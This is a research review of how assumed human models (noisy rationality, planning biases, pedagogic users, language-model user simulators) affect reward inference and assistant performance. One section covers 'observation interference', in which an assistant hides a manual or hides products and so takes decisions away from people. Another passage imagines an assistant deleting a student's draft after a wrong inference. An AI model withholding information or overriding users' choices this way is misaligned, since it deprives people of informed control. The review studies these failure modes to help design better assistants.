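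The same behaviour misleads an observer who assumes noisy rationality. A person who plans four steps ahead or fewer doesn't take the distant reward into account, and walks to the near one even if it is worth much less. The observer infers that the near reward is worth almost as much as the distant one. If we ignore walking time and set β to 1, the model gives the choice of the near reward a probability of 4.7% if the near reward is worth 1 and the distant one 4, and 50% if they are equal. Each trip to the near reward therefore multiplies the odds that the rewards are equal, rather than 1 and 4, by more than ten.

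In the random environments, this kind of error was often so bad that the observer would have done better to ignore the person and keep its initial beliefs. The damage from assuming the wrong model was far larger than the differences in error between correctly modelled biases. However, the noisy-rational observer always used β = 10, and fitting β might have prevented some of the damage, at least for short-sighted people.

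The researchers also simulated a driver merging between two cars, with four possible reward functions. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, it behaved much the same under all four, and an observer with the correct human model learned almost nothing about which one was true. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, the observer's average surprise at the true reward fell from 1.383 to 0.690. This is equivalent to raising its probability from 25%, a random guess among four, to 50%.

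A richer human model can help even if it is imperfect. In many of the random environments, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one who assumed noisy rationality. Confusing two kinds of short-sightedness, a steep discount factor and a limited number of planning steps, also did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness altogether.

Assuming the wrong kind of bias can cause a serious error in the inferred reward. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student's actual mistake is underestimating the work. A model that instead assumes a weakness for immediate pleasures may infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. An assistant acting on that inference might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

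### Learning the bias from data

If the type of bias is unknown, a neural network can try to learn it, as in the maze simulations. To make the comparison fair, Shah and colleagues used the same kind of network whether it learned how people plan or assumed that they were noisy-rational. Averaged over all 12 kinds of simulated person, assuming noisy rationality earned 79.7% of the maximum reward, about 7 and 10 percentage points less than the two main learning methods. The gains were far from even. Here are the results for the six kinds of people who acted noisily, using the method that first learned from mazes with known rewards:

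| Simulated person | Assume noisy rationality | Learn the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Gives in to temptations without expecting to | 77.3% | 98.5% |
| Foresees temptations and avoids them | 74.5% | 98.8% |
| Plans only a few steps ahead | 90.8% | 95.6% |
| Has no bias besides noise | 90.7% | 91.4% |
| Underestimates the chance that moves will succeed | 91.3% | 91.2% |
| Overestimates the chance that moves will succeed | 84.1% | 79.2% |

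Learning the bias helped a lot for people who struggle with temptation, made little difference for two of the other groups, and did worse than assuming noisy rationality for overconfident people. The two methods would therefore rank in opposite order on a testbed of overconfident people and a testbed of people who struggle with temptation. Whether the noisy-rational model fails depends on which mistakes the environment lets people make. In a maze with no small reward near the path, for example, people who struggle with temptation would look much like everyone else.

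These gains required 7,000 mazes with known rewards, all solved by a person with the same bias. Nobody could collect that much data from one real person. For people who planned perfectly, results also fell by more than ten percentage points when a network replaced the exact planner, a larger change than the average gain from learning the bias. Later networks may well approximate planning better, so the exact numbers matter less than the similar size of the two effects.

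### Ten people and a spacecraft

Hong and colleagues tested their theorem in several environments. In their gridworlds, a simulated person could stop at a nearby square worth 1 or risk a longer journey past lava to a goal worth 3. Each move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. Some simulated people underestimated this chance and headed for the goal too eagerly, while others were short-sighted and stopped too soon. The observer inferred the value of the goal by assuming that the person was noisily rational.

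As the biases grew, the reward error rose gradually. It rose much faster in one of the three grids than in the other two for the same bias. The divergence between the model and the person's behaviour also rose faster in that grid, so this divergence indicated the reward error better than the strength of the bias did. A designer who wants to know how much a bias matters should therefore measure its effect on behaviour in the actual environment.

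The next experiment used Lunar Lander, with landing pads in different places. The observer had to infer a single number, the pad's horizontal position. Simulated pilots who misjudged the engine's power, or who hadn't finished learning to fly, produced the same gradual pattern.

For the last experiment, ten people played a version with simple buttons. They tended not to allow for gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. An observer who assumes competent flying would presumably place the pad too close to where they came down. Hong and colleagues trained a behaviour-cloning model on the pooled recordings. They then gave the observer a series of human models that mixed this model with a near-optimal pilot in different proportions. The error in the pad's inferred position fell steadily as the behaviour-cloning model's share increased.

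This is encouraging but limited evidence about real people, because the "person" whose reward the observer inferred was the behaviour-cloning model itself. The best human model in the series was therefore exactly correct by construction, and mixing in more of it could not increase the divergence. The experiment does show that the reward error fell as the divergence fell, for mistakes that came from real play rather than from a researcher's formula. In practice, a better human model usually fixes some errors and introduces others, and a series of mixtures doesn't test that.

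The experiment also had only one unknown number, and most of the flying in the game depends on it. With more unknowns, such as how much a pilot cares about fuel, comfort and speed, different reward functions could produce nearly the same flight.

### Running the measurement

To measure the reward error in a testbed, researchers need people with assigned goals, a noisy-rational model with a fitted β, and a richer human model trained on other people. Asking people what they want is no substitute for assigning goals, because, as *Human irrationality* points out, their answers may be biased as well. The measurement then has four steps:

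1. Infer the reward from the same recordings under each human model. The list of candidate reward functions and the inference algorithm should stay the same, so that only the human model differs.
2. Find the best policy for each inferred reward, with the same planner each time and an exact one if possible.
3. Score each policy by the true reward.
4. Change the environment, and repeat the second and third steps with the rewards already inferred.

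A raw score means little without a baseline. Since a bad human model can be worse than none, the natural baseline is an AI that has never seen the person and acts on its initial beliefs:

score = [ J(inferred) − J(no data) ] / [ J(true) − J(no data) ]

Each J is the true reward earned by the best policy for the inferred reward, for the initial beliefs, or for the true reward. A score of 1 means the policy for the inferred reward earns as much as the policy for the true reward, 0 means watching the person gave no improvement over the initial beliefs, and a negative score means it made the policy worse.

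The fourth step catches errors that don't show up in the original environment. Suppose a maze has three squares worth 10, 6 and 2, and the observer infers the best square's value correctly but swaps the values of the other two. An AI with no data picks a square at random and earns 6 on average. In the original maze, an AI using the inferred reward goes to the best square and scores (10 − 6) / (10 − 6) = 1. If a new wall blocks that square, this AI goes to the square worth 2, while one with no data would earn 4 on average. The score is now (2 − 4) / (6 − 4) = −1.

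The difficulty of the test depends on what changes in the environment. New starting positions make a mild test, since any reward function whose best policies are correct everywhere will pass. New walls or different physics make a much harder one, which even a correct human model may fail, as on the melted ice. Researchers can check for this by simulating people who follow the richer model exactly and inferring their rewards with that same model. If the score in the changed environment is still poor, the cause is too little information about what people want in the original environment, rather than the noisy-rational model.

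## Measuring the cost to the assistant's help

An assistant acts while it is still learning what the person wants, and the person can react to what it does. Prediction scores and reward errors therefore can't measure how much help a person loses because of a poor human model. To measure that loss, researchers have to observe the assistant and the person working together.

### Training and testing the assistants

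The measurement starts by training one assistant with each human model, using the same algorithm and the same amount of training. Researchers then pair every assistant with every human model. If πᴴᵢ is the i-th human model and πᴿⱼ is the assistant trained with the j-th, the score for the pair is

help(i, j) = J(πᴴᵢ, πᴿⱼ) − J(πᴴᵢ alone)

A negative score means the person would do better without the assistant. Each human model should get the most help from the assistant that trained with it. If another assistant helps it more, the training probably did not work properly, and the other scores are suspect too.

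How much an assistant helps depends heavily on the algorithm used to train it. In the Minecraft testbed, Laidlaw and colleagues trained assistants with the same human model but different algorithms. The best assistant trained with PPO built 7% of the house, while one trained with their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, built 27%. If the algorithm leaves every assistant nearly useless, we can't tell from their scores which human model is better.

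The last step replaces the simulated people with real ones. These people should also do the task alone and, if possible, with an expert human helper, to show how much help was possible. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) used both comparisons in a study of 25 people playing Overcooked. Only one of its four AI agents scored higher than an expert human partner (p = 0.045). *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) paired Overcooked agents first with each other, then with human proxies (trained models that stand in for people), and finally with 73 people. Each person played with agents from all six training methods in random order. Both studies compared training methods, but the same design would work for comparing human models.

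### Why mistakes cost more in cooperation

AI systems that learned mostly by playing against copies of themselves have done very well against human experts in games such as Go. Carroll and colleagues argue that this works because the games are competitive. In one of their examples, an AI makes a move that would earn it 3 points against a perfect opponent, but its human opponent makes a mistake and the AI gets 7. In a cooperative example, the AI makes a move that would earn 8 points if its partner played perfectly, but the partner makes a mistake and they get 1, the worst possible result.

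Suppose the AI in the cooperative game also had a safe move worth 5 points whatever its partner did. Trying for 8 would then be better only if the partner's chance of making a mistake was below 3/7, or about 43%. With β = 1, the noisy-rational formula gives a mistake that loses 7 points a probability of about 0.1%, so an AI that relied on the formula would always try for 8. With a partner who made this mistake out of habit, the AI would earn 1 point every time instead of 5.

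Carroll and colleagues tested their argument in Overcooked. They trained one behaviour-cloning model on half of their recordings and used it as an agent's training partner. They trained a second model on the other half to serve as the human proxy. Agents trained with copies of themselves scored very well with those copies, but with the proxy they struggled to match an agent that only imitated people. The agent trained with the first behaviour-cloning model did much better with the proxy. The researchers also trained an agent with the proxy itself to estimate the highest score any agent could reach with it.

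Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each with one of three agents. The choice of agent clearly affected the score (F(2, 224) = 6.49, p < 0.01). The agent trained with a cloned partner outscored the one trained with copies of itself (p = 0.01) and the one trained with a varied population of agents (p < 0.01). It scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as the better of the other two agents in the remaining two. In some kitchens, it also outscored pairs of people.

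Nobody in this study played alone, but the researchers' cut-off for discarding bad recordings gives a rough baseline for solo play. They estimated that one person could earn about 220 points in 1,200 steps in the Cramped Room kitchen. At that rate, one person would deliver fewer than four soups in the 400 steps over which they scored the agents.

The differences were smaller with people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learn to work around an inflexible partner, which their proxy couldn't do. In Coordination Ring, for example, the agents trained with copies of themselves usually kept to one direction around the loop and collided with people until the people gave way. Testing with a proxy that never adapts probably overstates how much a bad human model reduces the assistant's help.

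The cloned partner may instead have succeeded because its more random behaviour led the agent into more varied situations, whether or not the partner resembled a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because training with a varied population didn't solve the problem. The later OvercookedV2 results make it more plausible, since more varied training removed most of a similar gap. Training another agent with a partner that is equally random but not humanlike would help to settle the question.

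### A noisy-rational partner in Overcooked

Training an agent with copies of itself prepares it for a partner who plays as well as it does. Laidlaw and Dragan tested assistants trained for a noisy-rational partner. They trained others with either the Boltzmann policy distribution, which allows for habits, or a behaviour-cloning model. They then paired all of them with a human proxy, rather than real people, in three kitchens.

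The assistants trained with the noisy-rational model tended to score poorly. Those trained with the Boltzmann policy distribution did better in all three kitchens and came close to those trained with behaviour cloning. The behaviour-cloning assistants had an advantage because the proxy had learned from the same kind of recordings as their training partner. The Boltzmann policy distribution used no recordings, so its lead over the noisy-rational model is more convincing. But the noisy-rational model used the unfitted β of 10, and a fitted value might have narrowed the gap.

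Some of the assistants trained with the Boltzmann policy distribution could remember the person's earlier actions, which should have let them adapt to the person's habits, but memory made little difference. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that assistants with a memory may be harder to train, but the proxy could also be responsible. If it chose each action from the current state alone, as the one in the earlier study did, it had no personal habits for the assistants to learn.

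### The Minecraft assistants

Laidlaw and colleagues tested every combination of assistant and human model in Minecraft. They trained an assistant with each of their eight human models, then had it play 100 episodes with every model. These are the results for four of the assistants, measured by how many blocks the simulated person placed or broke:

| Assistant trained with | Actions by the best piKL human | House finished by that pair | Median actions across all eight humans |
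|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 250 | 91% | 241 |
| PPO (approximately noisy-rational) | 230 | 93% | 227 |
| AlphaZero | 215 | 90% | 212 |
| Best behaviour cloning | 204 | 92% | 201 |
| Best piKL | 183 | 91% | 182 |

When the simulated person was the best piKL model, which combines behaviour cloning with planning, the noisy-rational assistant saved 20 actions out of 250. The piKL assistant saved 67, and about the same share of the house was finished.

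This comparison favours the piKL assistant, because it trained with that human model. The median across all eight human models is less fair than it looks, because six of them learned from the same few recordings. AlphaZero used no recordings, and when it played the human's role, the two assistants were almost equally useful. The noisy-rational assistant reduced the number of actions from 519 to 368, and the piKL assistant to 352.

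When the PPO model played the human, every assistant increased the number of human actions. The noisy-rational assistant, which had trained with this model, increased it the least, from 389 to 401. One reason may be that training rewarded correct blocks rather than fewer human actions. Another may be that the PPO model builds so fast alone that an assistant has little to do. An assistant trained with it may never learn to help a slower partner.

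Carroll and colleagues noticed a similar problem with an Overcooked agent that planned its moves in advance. Much of its loss with the proxy seemed to come from planning for a partner who moved faster than people do. As with prediction, slowing the simulated person down might reduce that loss.

The human study had 16 participants, each of whom built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone and with three different helpers, in an order that varied between participants. Nobody told them which helper they had. They rated its helpfulness from 1 to 5:

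| Helper | Average rating | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant trained to imitate a human helper | 1.7 | ±0.3 |
| AssistanceZero, trained with the best piKL model | 3.1 | ±0.4 |
| Expert human | 4.0 | ±0.5 |

People placed and broke fewer blocks with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone (p < 0.05). They were impressed that after they had broken one or two wrong blocks, the assistant would break similar ones.

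The study shows that a game-trained assistant can help real people. It did not test an assistant trained with a noisy-rational model, so it doesn't measure how much worse that assistant would have been. The imitation-trained assistant is no substitute, because it learned in a completely different way. Measuring the difference directly would require adding the PPO-trained assistant to the same study.

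### Assistants that hide information

The noisy-rational model can also give an assistant a reason to hide information from the person it is helping. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) call this observation interference, which means choosing an action that gives the person less information than another action with the same effects and rewards.

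In one of their examples, someone has to run a computer command with one of two flags (settings). The better flag is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the other is worth 0. The assistant can show a full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary that only names the better flag. With the summary, the person knows that the better flag is worth 4 on average. If β = 1, the noisy-rational formula predicts the following mistakes:

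| What the person reads | Chance of choosing the wrong flag | Cost of the mistake | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 1.8% | 4 | 0.072 |
| Manual, when the better flag is worth 1 | 26.9% | 1 | 0.269 |
| Manual, when the better flag is worth 7 | 0.09% | 7 | 0.006 |

The average loss with the manual is halfway between the last two rows, or 0.138. The person therefore earns 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, so the assistant hides the manual.

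Hiding the manual is worthwhile only if β is above about 0.774. A noisier person, with a lower β, makes serious mistakes more often, and the manual prevents many of them by showing when a lot is at stake. A perfectly rational person would earn 4 with or without the manual.

Emmons and colleagues motivate the example by noting that a long manual is easier to misread, but the formula doesn't include length. It assumes only that people choose carelessly when little is at stake. A real person who reads that one flag is slightly better will probably just use it. In that case, hiding the manual has no benefit and deprives the person of information that might be useful later, such as whether the choice is worth checking.

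Another of their examples shows how much β matters. A person chooses one of five products, each of which has two qualities drawn at random between 0 and 1. The person sees only the first quality, and the assistant sees the second for two of the products. The assistant can't send messages, but it can hide products. In their simulations with β at 0.01, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, which effectively makes the choice for the person.

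This policy would be bad for someone who chooses carefully. The rules of the game imply that a perfectly rational person earns 1.33 on average when they see all five products, but 1.21 when they see only the assistant's pick. So if designers set β far too low, the assistant would take decisions away from people who make them well.

An assistant can have a reason to hide information even when its human model is good. If it knows which versions of a program will work and has no other way to tell the person, it might remove the others from a list, even if that person is perfectly rational. Emmons and colleagues prove that the assistant no longer has this reason when it can communicate freely. A designer who sees an assistant hiding information could therefore let it send messages and, if it still hides information, retrain it with a richer human model.

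### People who teach

The usual noisy-rational model describes a person who pursues a goal without considering what the robot will learn from their actions. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call such a person literal, and call someone who chooses actions partly to teach the robot pedagogic. They also call a robot literal or pedagogic, depending on which kind of person it assumes it is helping.

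In their example, a robot watches someone walk to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. The pavement is always allowed. If the grass is allowed too, a literal person uses each half the time, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts at 50% and sees the person take the pavement. A robot that assumes the person is literal lowers its probability that the grass is allowed to one third, and a robot that assumes the person is pedagogic lowers it to zero. The second robot may have ruled out the truth if the person is actually literal, whereas the first is only less certain than it could be if the person is actually pedagogic.

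Milli and Dragan prove a general version of this for any game in which the person and the robot share a payoff U. H₀ and R₀ are the literal person and robot, and H₁ and R₁ are the pedagogic ones:

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best possible partner for H₁, the second because H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does, and the third because R₀ is the best possible partner for H₀. A literal robot with a pedagogic person therefore never does worse than a pedagogic robot with a literal person.

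The test used demonstrations from 60 people in a grid with three colours of tile. Each colour could either be safe or deduct 2 points. Some people earned points only for their own path. Others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would receive the learner's points as a bonus. The robots had to identify which of eight possible reward functions was correct.

As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. Unexpectedly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with people who were teaching, although this difference wasn't statistically significant. The pedagogic model described 70% of those people better than the literal model did. Simulating a population with that mix reduced the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90% and hardly affected the literal robot's. Milli and Dragan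 acknowledge that this explains only part of the result.

The pedagogic model didn't help in this experiment, although someone looking only at this grid's prediction scores would have expected it to. Milli and Dragan also construct a small example in which the human model that predicts behaviour better is worse at identifying the goal. However, the example depends on a mistaken prior. The robot treats two goals as equally likely, although one of them produced six of the nine observations. With a prior that matches those frequencies, the better predictor is also better at identifying the goal. When one human model scores better on prediction but worse on identifying the goal, researchers should check the prior before attributing the difference to the human model.

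### Assistants for other kinds of people

Several methods from 2026 replace the usual noisy-rational model of a person with a different one. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* assumes a pedagogic person, who predicts how a literal robot would respond to each action and tends to choose the action with the best result. It keeps the noisy-rational formula, but the value of each action now takes the robot's response into account.

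The paper's example is a block-building task with two possible shapes. At one point, the first shape needs a block at the side, while the second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. A literal person with a very high β always places the next block at the side for the first shape, and does so half the time for the second. A block at the side therefore raises the robot's probability for the first shape from b to 2b / (1 + b). If the robot starts at 25%, it reaches only 40% and builds the second shape. Someone who wants the first shape has no move that would prevent this, and a higher β wouldn't help.

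A robot that expects to be taught takes a block at the side as a request for the first shape. If a literal person wants the second shape, they will place a block at the side half the time, and the robot will then build the wrong shape. The paper argues that such a robot at least reacts more strongly to what people do, so they have more control over it. This is plausible, given how people in Overcooked adapted to their partners, but only a test with people could show whether they learn to use that control.

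*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) assumes much more of the person. In its game, the two players meet repeatedly and the person's preference can change every round. The person follows a learning algorithm that plans for both players, carries out the human half of the plan, and changes plans rarely enough for the assistant to keep up.

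They prove that, over enough rounds, the pair earns at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. Ignoring logarithmic factors, reducing the average shortfall from this guarantee tenfold may take about 10,000 times as many rounds, or 100 times as many if the players agree on a code beforehand. Few real users would follow such an algorithm, so the theorems are better evidence of what is possible than of how an assistant would do with ordinary people.

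*Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) makes a more modest assumption. Its assistant can only give advice. In the simplest version, the user accepts each suggestion with a fixed probability α and otherwise does what they would have done anyway, however irrational. Unlike a noisy-rational person, this user is no more likely to accept a suggestion when more is at stake.

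Good advice can hurt such a user. Suppose the user can turn left for a certain reward of 0.5, or turn right and face a second choice between −1 and +1. Alone, the user always turns left, and would choose at random if they ever reached the second choice. The best plan is to turn right and then choose +1, so an assistant that ignores the user's weaknesses recommends that. The expected reward is then

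(1 − α)/2 + α²

The first term covers users who ignore the advice and turn left. The others reach the second choice, where their expected reward is α because they may ignore the next suggestion. At α = 0.25, the total expected reward is 0.44, less than the 0.5 the user earns alone. The advice helps only if α is above 0.5, and below that the assistant should recommend turning left.

Dieckow and Murena's assistant estimates α and the user's habits from how the user responds to its suggestions. When α was 0.3 or lower in simulated grid worlds, it did much better than an assistant that always recommended the best plan. In a separate test of an assistant with a fixed estimate of α, performance dropped most when the estimate was far too high. Dieckow and Murena have not yet tested the method with people, whose willingness to take advice may change after a few bad suggestions.

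## Testbeds that simulate the human

A test of an assistant can involve two human models. The assistant may use one to interpret what people do, while the testbed uses another to simulate the person. Whether the noisy-rational model fails then depends on how the designer built the simulation.

### A result fixed in advance

Suppose a simulated cook follows the noisy-rational formula with β = 1 when choosing between a nearby pot worth 1 and a distant pot worth 0, and an AI assumes the same formula and β. With enough data, the AI's cross-entropy settles at 0.582, all of which comes from the randomness in the cook's choices. No other human model can achieve a lower cross-entropy, so the noisy-rational model can't fail in this testbed, however complicated the kitchen is.

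A designer can avoid this by scripting a bias, but then the failure is just as predetermined. For example, a simulated walker might choose the 22-minute route to work over the 20-minute one with probability q each day. With β fixed at 1 per minute, the noisy-rational model has a cross-entropy of 0.127 + 2q, so it does worse than a coin flip whenever q is above 0.28. The designer can make the model fail by setting q to 0.9 or succeed by setting it to 0.1, and learns nothing from either result about how people choose a route to work.

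The failure would be informative if q came from a measurement, such as recordings of commuters who take the longer route nine days out of ten. The human proxies in Overcooked do get their behaviour from recordings, but they reproduce only the patterns that training captured.

### The simulated teachers of B-Pref

A benchmark by Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), *B-Pref*, contains both kinds of simulated person. It tests algorithms that learn a reward function from someone's choices between pairs of short clips, and then train a simulated robot to earn that reward. Six simulated teachers, all of whom know the true reward, answer the questions:

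| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the clip with more reward |
| Stoc | Follows the noisy-rational formula with β = 1 |
| Mistake | Answers like Oracle, but reverses 10% of its answers |
| Skip | Gives no answer if both clips contain too little reward |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the two rewards are close |
| Myopic | Counts each step of a clip 0.9 times as much as the next, so the end matters most |

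Both algorithms that Lee and colleagues tested assume the noisy-rational formula. This assumption is correct by construction for Stoc, apart from any limits of the neural network that represents the reward, but wrong for Mistake, which gets 10% of comparisons wrong whether they are easy or hard. An algorithm that saw Mistake compare only one pair of clips, many times over, would infer a reward gap of log 9, or about 2.2 points, whether the true gap was 1 or 10.

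The algorithms often did badly with both Stoc and Mistake. If the wrong human model were the main problem, they should have done well with Stoc. But when two clips differ by one point, Stoc prefers the worse one 26.9% of the time, and the algorithms can ask only a limited number of questions. A low score with a simulated person therefore doesn't show that the assumed human model is wrong. Researchers could measure how much of the loss comes from the model by telling the algorithm that Mistake reverses 10% of its answers and seeing how much its score improves.

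Imperfect answers can even help. Equal and Skip were more useful than Oracle for teaching a four-legged robot to walk. One possible reason is that the algorithm can learn from a tie that two rewards are close, but not from a forced choice.

Because each teacher departs from Oracle in only one way, B-Pref is good at showing which departures an algorithm can't handle. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that no single teacher may match real behaviour. Later papers have reused the teachers, including *RIME* (2024), which presents a method for learning from noisy preferences. An algorithm that does well with Mistake can cope with random reversals, but it may still fail with a real teacher who takes fast movement for progress, because that teacher would make the same error every time.

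### Language models as customers

Testbeds for language-model agents seldom use the noisy-rational formula, because nobody can list every message a customer might send and assign each one a value. Instead, a user simulator plays the customer, usually a general-purpose language model with a prompt that describes the customer's goal. This simulator has replaced the noisy-rational model as the easy default that needs no human data, so the question is whether it fails.

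In τ-bench, an agent handles requests about flights or shopping orders, and a program checks whether it has left the company's database in the right state. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compares human and simulated customers on these tasks, using GPT-5.2 as the agent with both. When three people played the customer in each task, the agent succeeded 63.6% of the time. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, and its highest success rate was 77.8%, which is 14.2 percentage points above its rate with people.

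In one task, a customer returns an air purifier. When asked for a name and ZIP code, the person playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and they needed eight turns to finish the task. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote polite full sentences and finished in three. Across all tasks, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. Only 15.3% of people's messages contained a polite expression, compared with 49.0% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o also suggested a different approach more than twice as often as people did, whereas a person might just repeat that the agent had the wrong reservation.

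The paper combines such comparisons in a User-Sim Index, which is the average of six scores out of 100:

USI = [ D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval ] / 6

D1 to D4 cover communication style, how the customer shares information, clarification, and reactions to errors. Each is an average over several habits. If a habit has a rate of M in the simulator and H in people, its score is

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

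GPT-4o's politeness, for example, scores 48. ECE, the expected calibration error, is the average gap between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people across five levels of task difficulty, weighted by the number of tasks at each level. Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's.

| | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | UserLM-8b |
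|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style (D1) | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 26.4 | 30.8 |
| Sharing information (D2) | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 |
| Clarification (D3) | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 50.8 | 56.8 |
| Reactions to errors (D4) | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 48.9 | 80.0 |
| Ratings of the agent (Eval) | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 72.7 | 67.4 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.081 | 0.119 | 0.096 | 0.081 | 0.140 |
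| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 | 60.3 | 62.0 |

The column for people compares different groups of participants. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the fourth-lowest index, but its calibration error was the lowest of all the simulators and no larger than the error between groups of people. The agent succeeded about as often with Claude as with people, even though Claude didn't behave much like a customer. The calibration error is therefore more useful than the overall index when the main goal is to predict success rates.

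Better instructions didn't easily fix the simulators. On 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people, but expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people. The calibration error grew from 0.18 to 0.29.

Replacing the simulator also leaves the scoring program in place. When the program marked a conversation as a failure, people judged it successful 70.6% of the time. The participants were themselves playing a role, so their patience may have differed from that of someone with a broken air purifier at home.

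### Which simulator, and which people

Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the model that simulated the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a developer changes the simulator between tests of two versions of an agent, a nine-point improvement might come from the simulator alone.

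The study with people used 18 tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels, ranging from tasks where the agent never succeeded with a simulated customer to tasks where it always did. The average success rate was therefore 50% with the simulator by design, and it was 45.2% with participants in the United States. These averages are close only because errors in opposite directions cancel. The size of the gap averaged 15.1 points across the six levels. On the hardest tasks, where the agent never succeeded with the simulator, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time, but on tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time.

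Some of this pattern may come from how Seshadri and colleagues measured difficulty. They ran each task five times, and a task with a true success rate of 20% has about a one-in-three chance of failing every run and being counted among the hardest tasks. Running the same simulator again would probably produce some successes on those tasks too.

This problem doesn't affect comparisons between groups of people, because every group's tasks came from the same set of 18. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained significant after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty (p < 0.001). Calibration errors were 11.7 and 20.3 points, respectively. Among people aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, respectively, although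 the second figure comes from only 22 people. Success rates for young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria were between 43.5% and 46.2%, and the differences between countries weren't significant. A simulator that is fairly accurate for some customers can therefore be much less accurate for others, so checking one against "real people" requires deciding which people to compare it with.

The simulator also changed why conversations failed. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of the failures with people, where the customer had usually made the mistake. A developer who studied only the simulated failures might work on the agent's tool use and neglect how it responds when a customer misreads a question.

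### Looking human

Other simulators are much harder to tell from people. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) turned 109 recorded sessions between programmers and coding agents into tasks for new agents. Its simulator has information on what the original programmer wanted and what prompted each of their messages. After each agent turn, the simulator either sends a message or stays silent.

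Four judges compared pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and chose the one they thought was real. In 312 judgments, they picked the simulated session 46% of the time (95% confidence interval 40.5% to 51.6%), while guessing would give 50%. The simulator is clearly more convincing than the polite customers of τ-bench, probably because it follows a particular person's session rather than a general description.

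However, a user can sound real and still approve broken code or forget a requirement. Wu and colleagues checked for omissions with a measure called Intent Coverage:

0.70 × recall + 0.30 × precision

Recall is the weighted share of the original programmer's requests that the simulator passed on, and precision reflects how well it stayed within what the programmer wanted. Recall was between 0.71 and 0.74 for all seven agents, so by this measure the simulator failed to pass on more than a quarter of the requests. The loss was about equal across agents, which makes comparisons between them fairer. But Wu and colleagues didn't repeat the test with live programmers, so we don't know whether people would have produced the same ranking.

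Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested such quality measures by sabotaging a simulator in ten ways, such as changing the user's goal, removing requirements, or telling the simulator to favour one agent. Measures adapted from SWE-Together detected six of the ten faults but missed the changed goals and the favouritism, which is a serious gap in a test meant to rank agents. Two other sets of measures also missed the favouritism.

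Zhou and colleagues proposed their own measures, which detected all ten faults, though the same team had designed the faults. One fault, cutting conversations short, wrongly raised some of the scores for how closely simulated users resemble real ones as a group, because the unaltered simulator took more turns than real users do.

They also compared six simulators on 351 real sessions. The one whose ranking of agents best matched the reference ranking came from *SimulatorArena* (2025), a study of whether simulators and real users rate assistants alike in maths tutoring and document writing. A different simulator, which Zhou and colleagues had built from profiles of individual users, resembled real users most closely. The reference ranking was imperfect because it relied on a language model to label real users' reactions. But the result agrees with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's on τ-bench, where a simulator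 that behaved unlike people led to fairly accurate success rates. A testbed that ranks agents therefore needs evidence that its simulator produces the right test scores, even if the simulator closely resembles real users.

### User models trained on real conversations

A simulator can also learn from real users, much as behaviour cloning learns from recorded play. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained UserLM-8b on 343,951 conversations between people and ChatGPT. The model learns to predict the user's next message, or the end of the conversation, from the conversation so far and a short summary of what the user wants.

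On conversations from new users, UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 4.33 per token (a word or part of a word), compared with 21.40 for a prompted assistant model of the same size. Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, so these correspond to cross-entropies of 1.47 and 3.06. A smaller assistant from the same family predicted users better than the larger one, with a perplexity of 16.08. Naous and colleagues conclude that better assistants make worse simulators. This is plausible given how assistants learn to write, but they compared only a few models.

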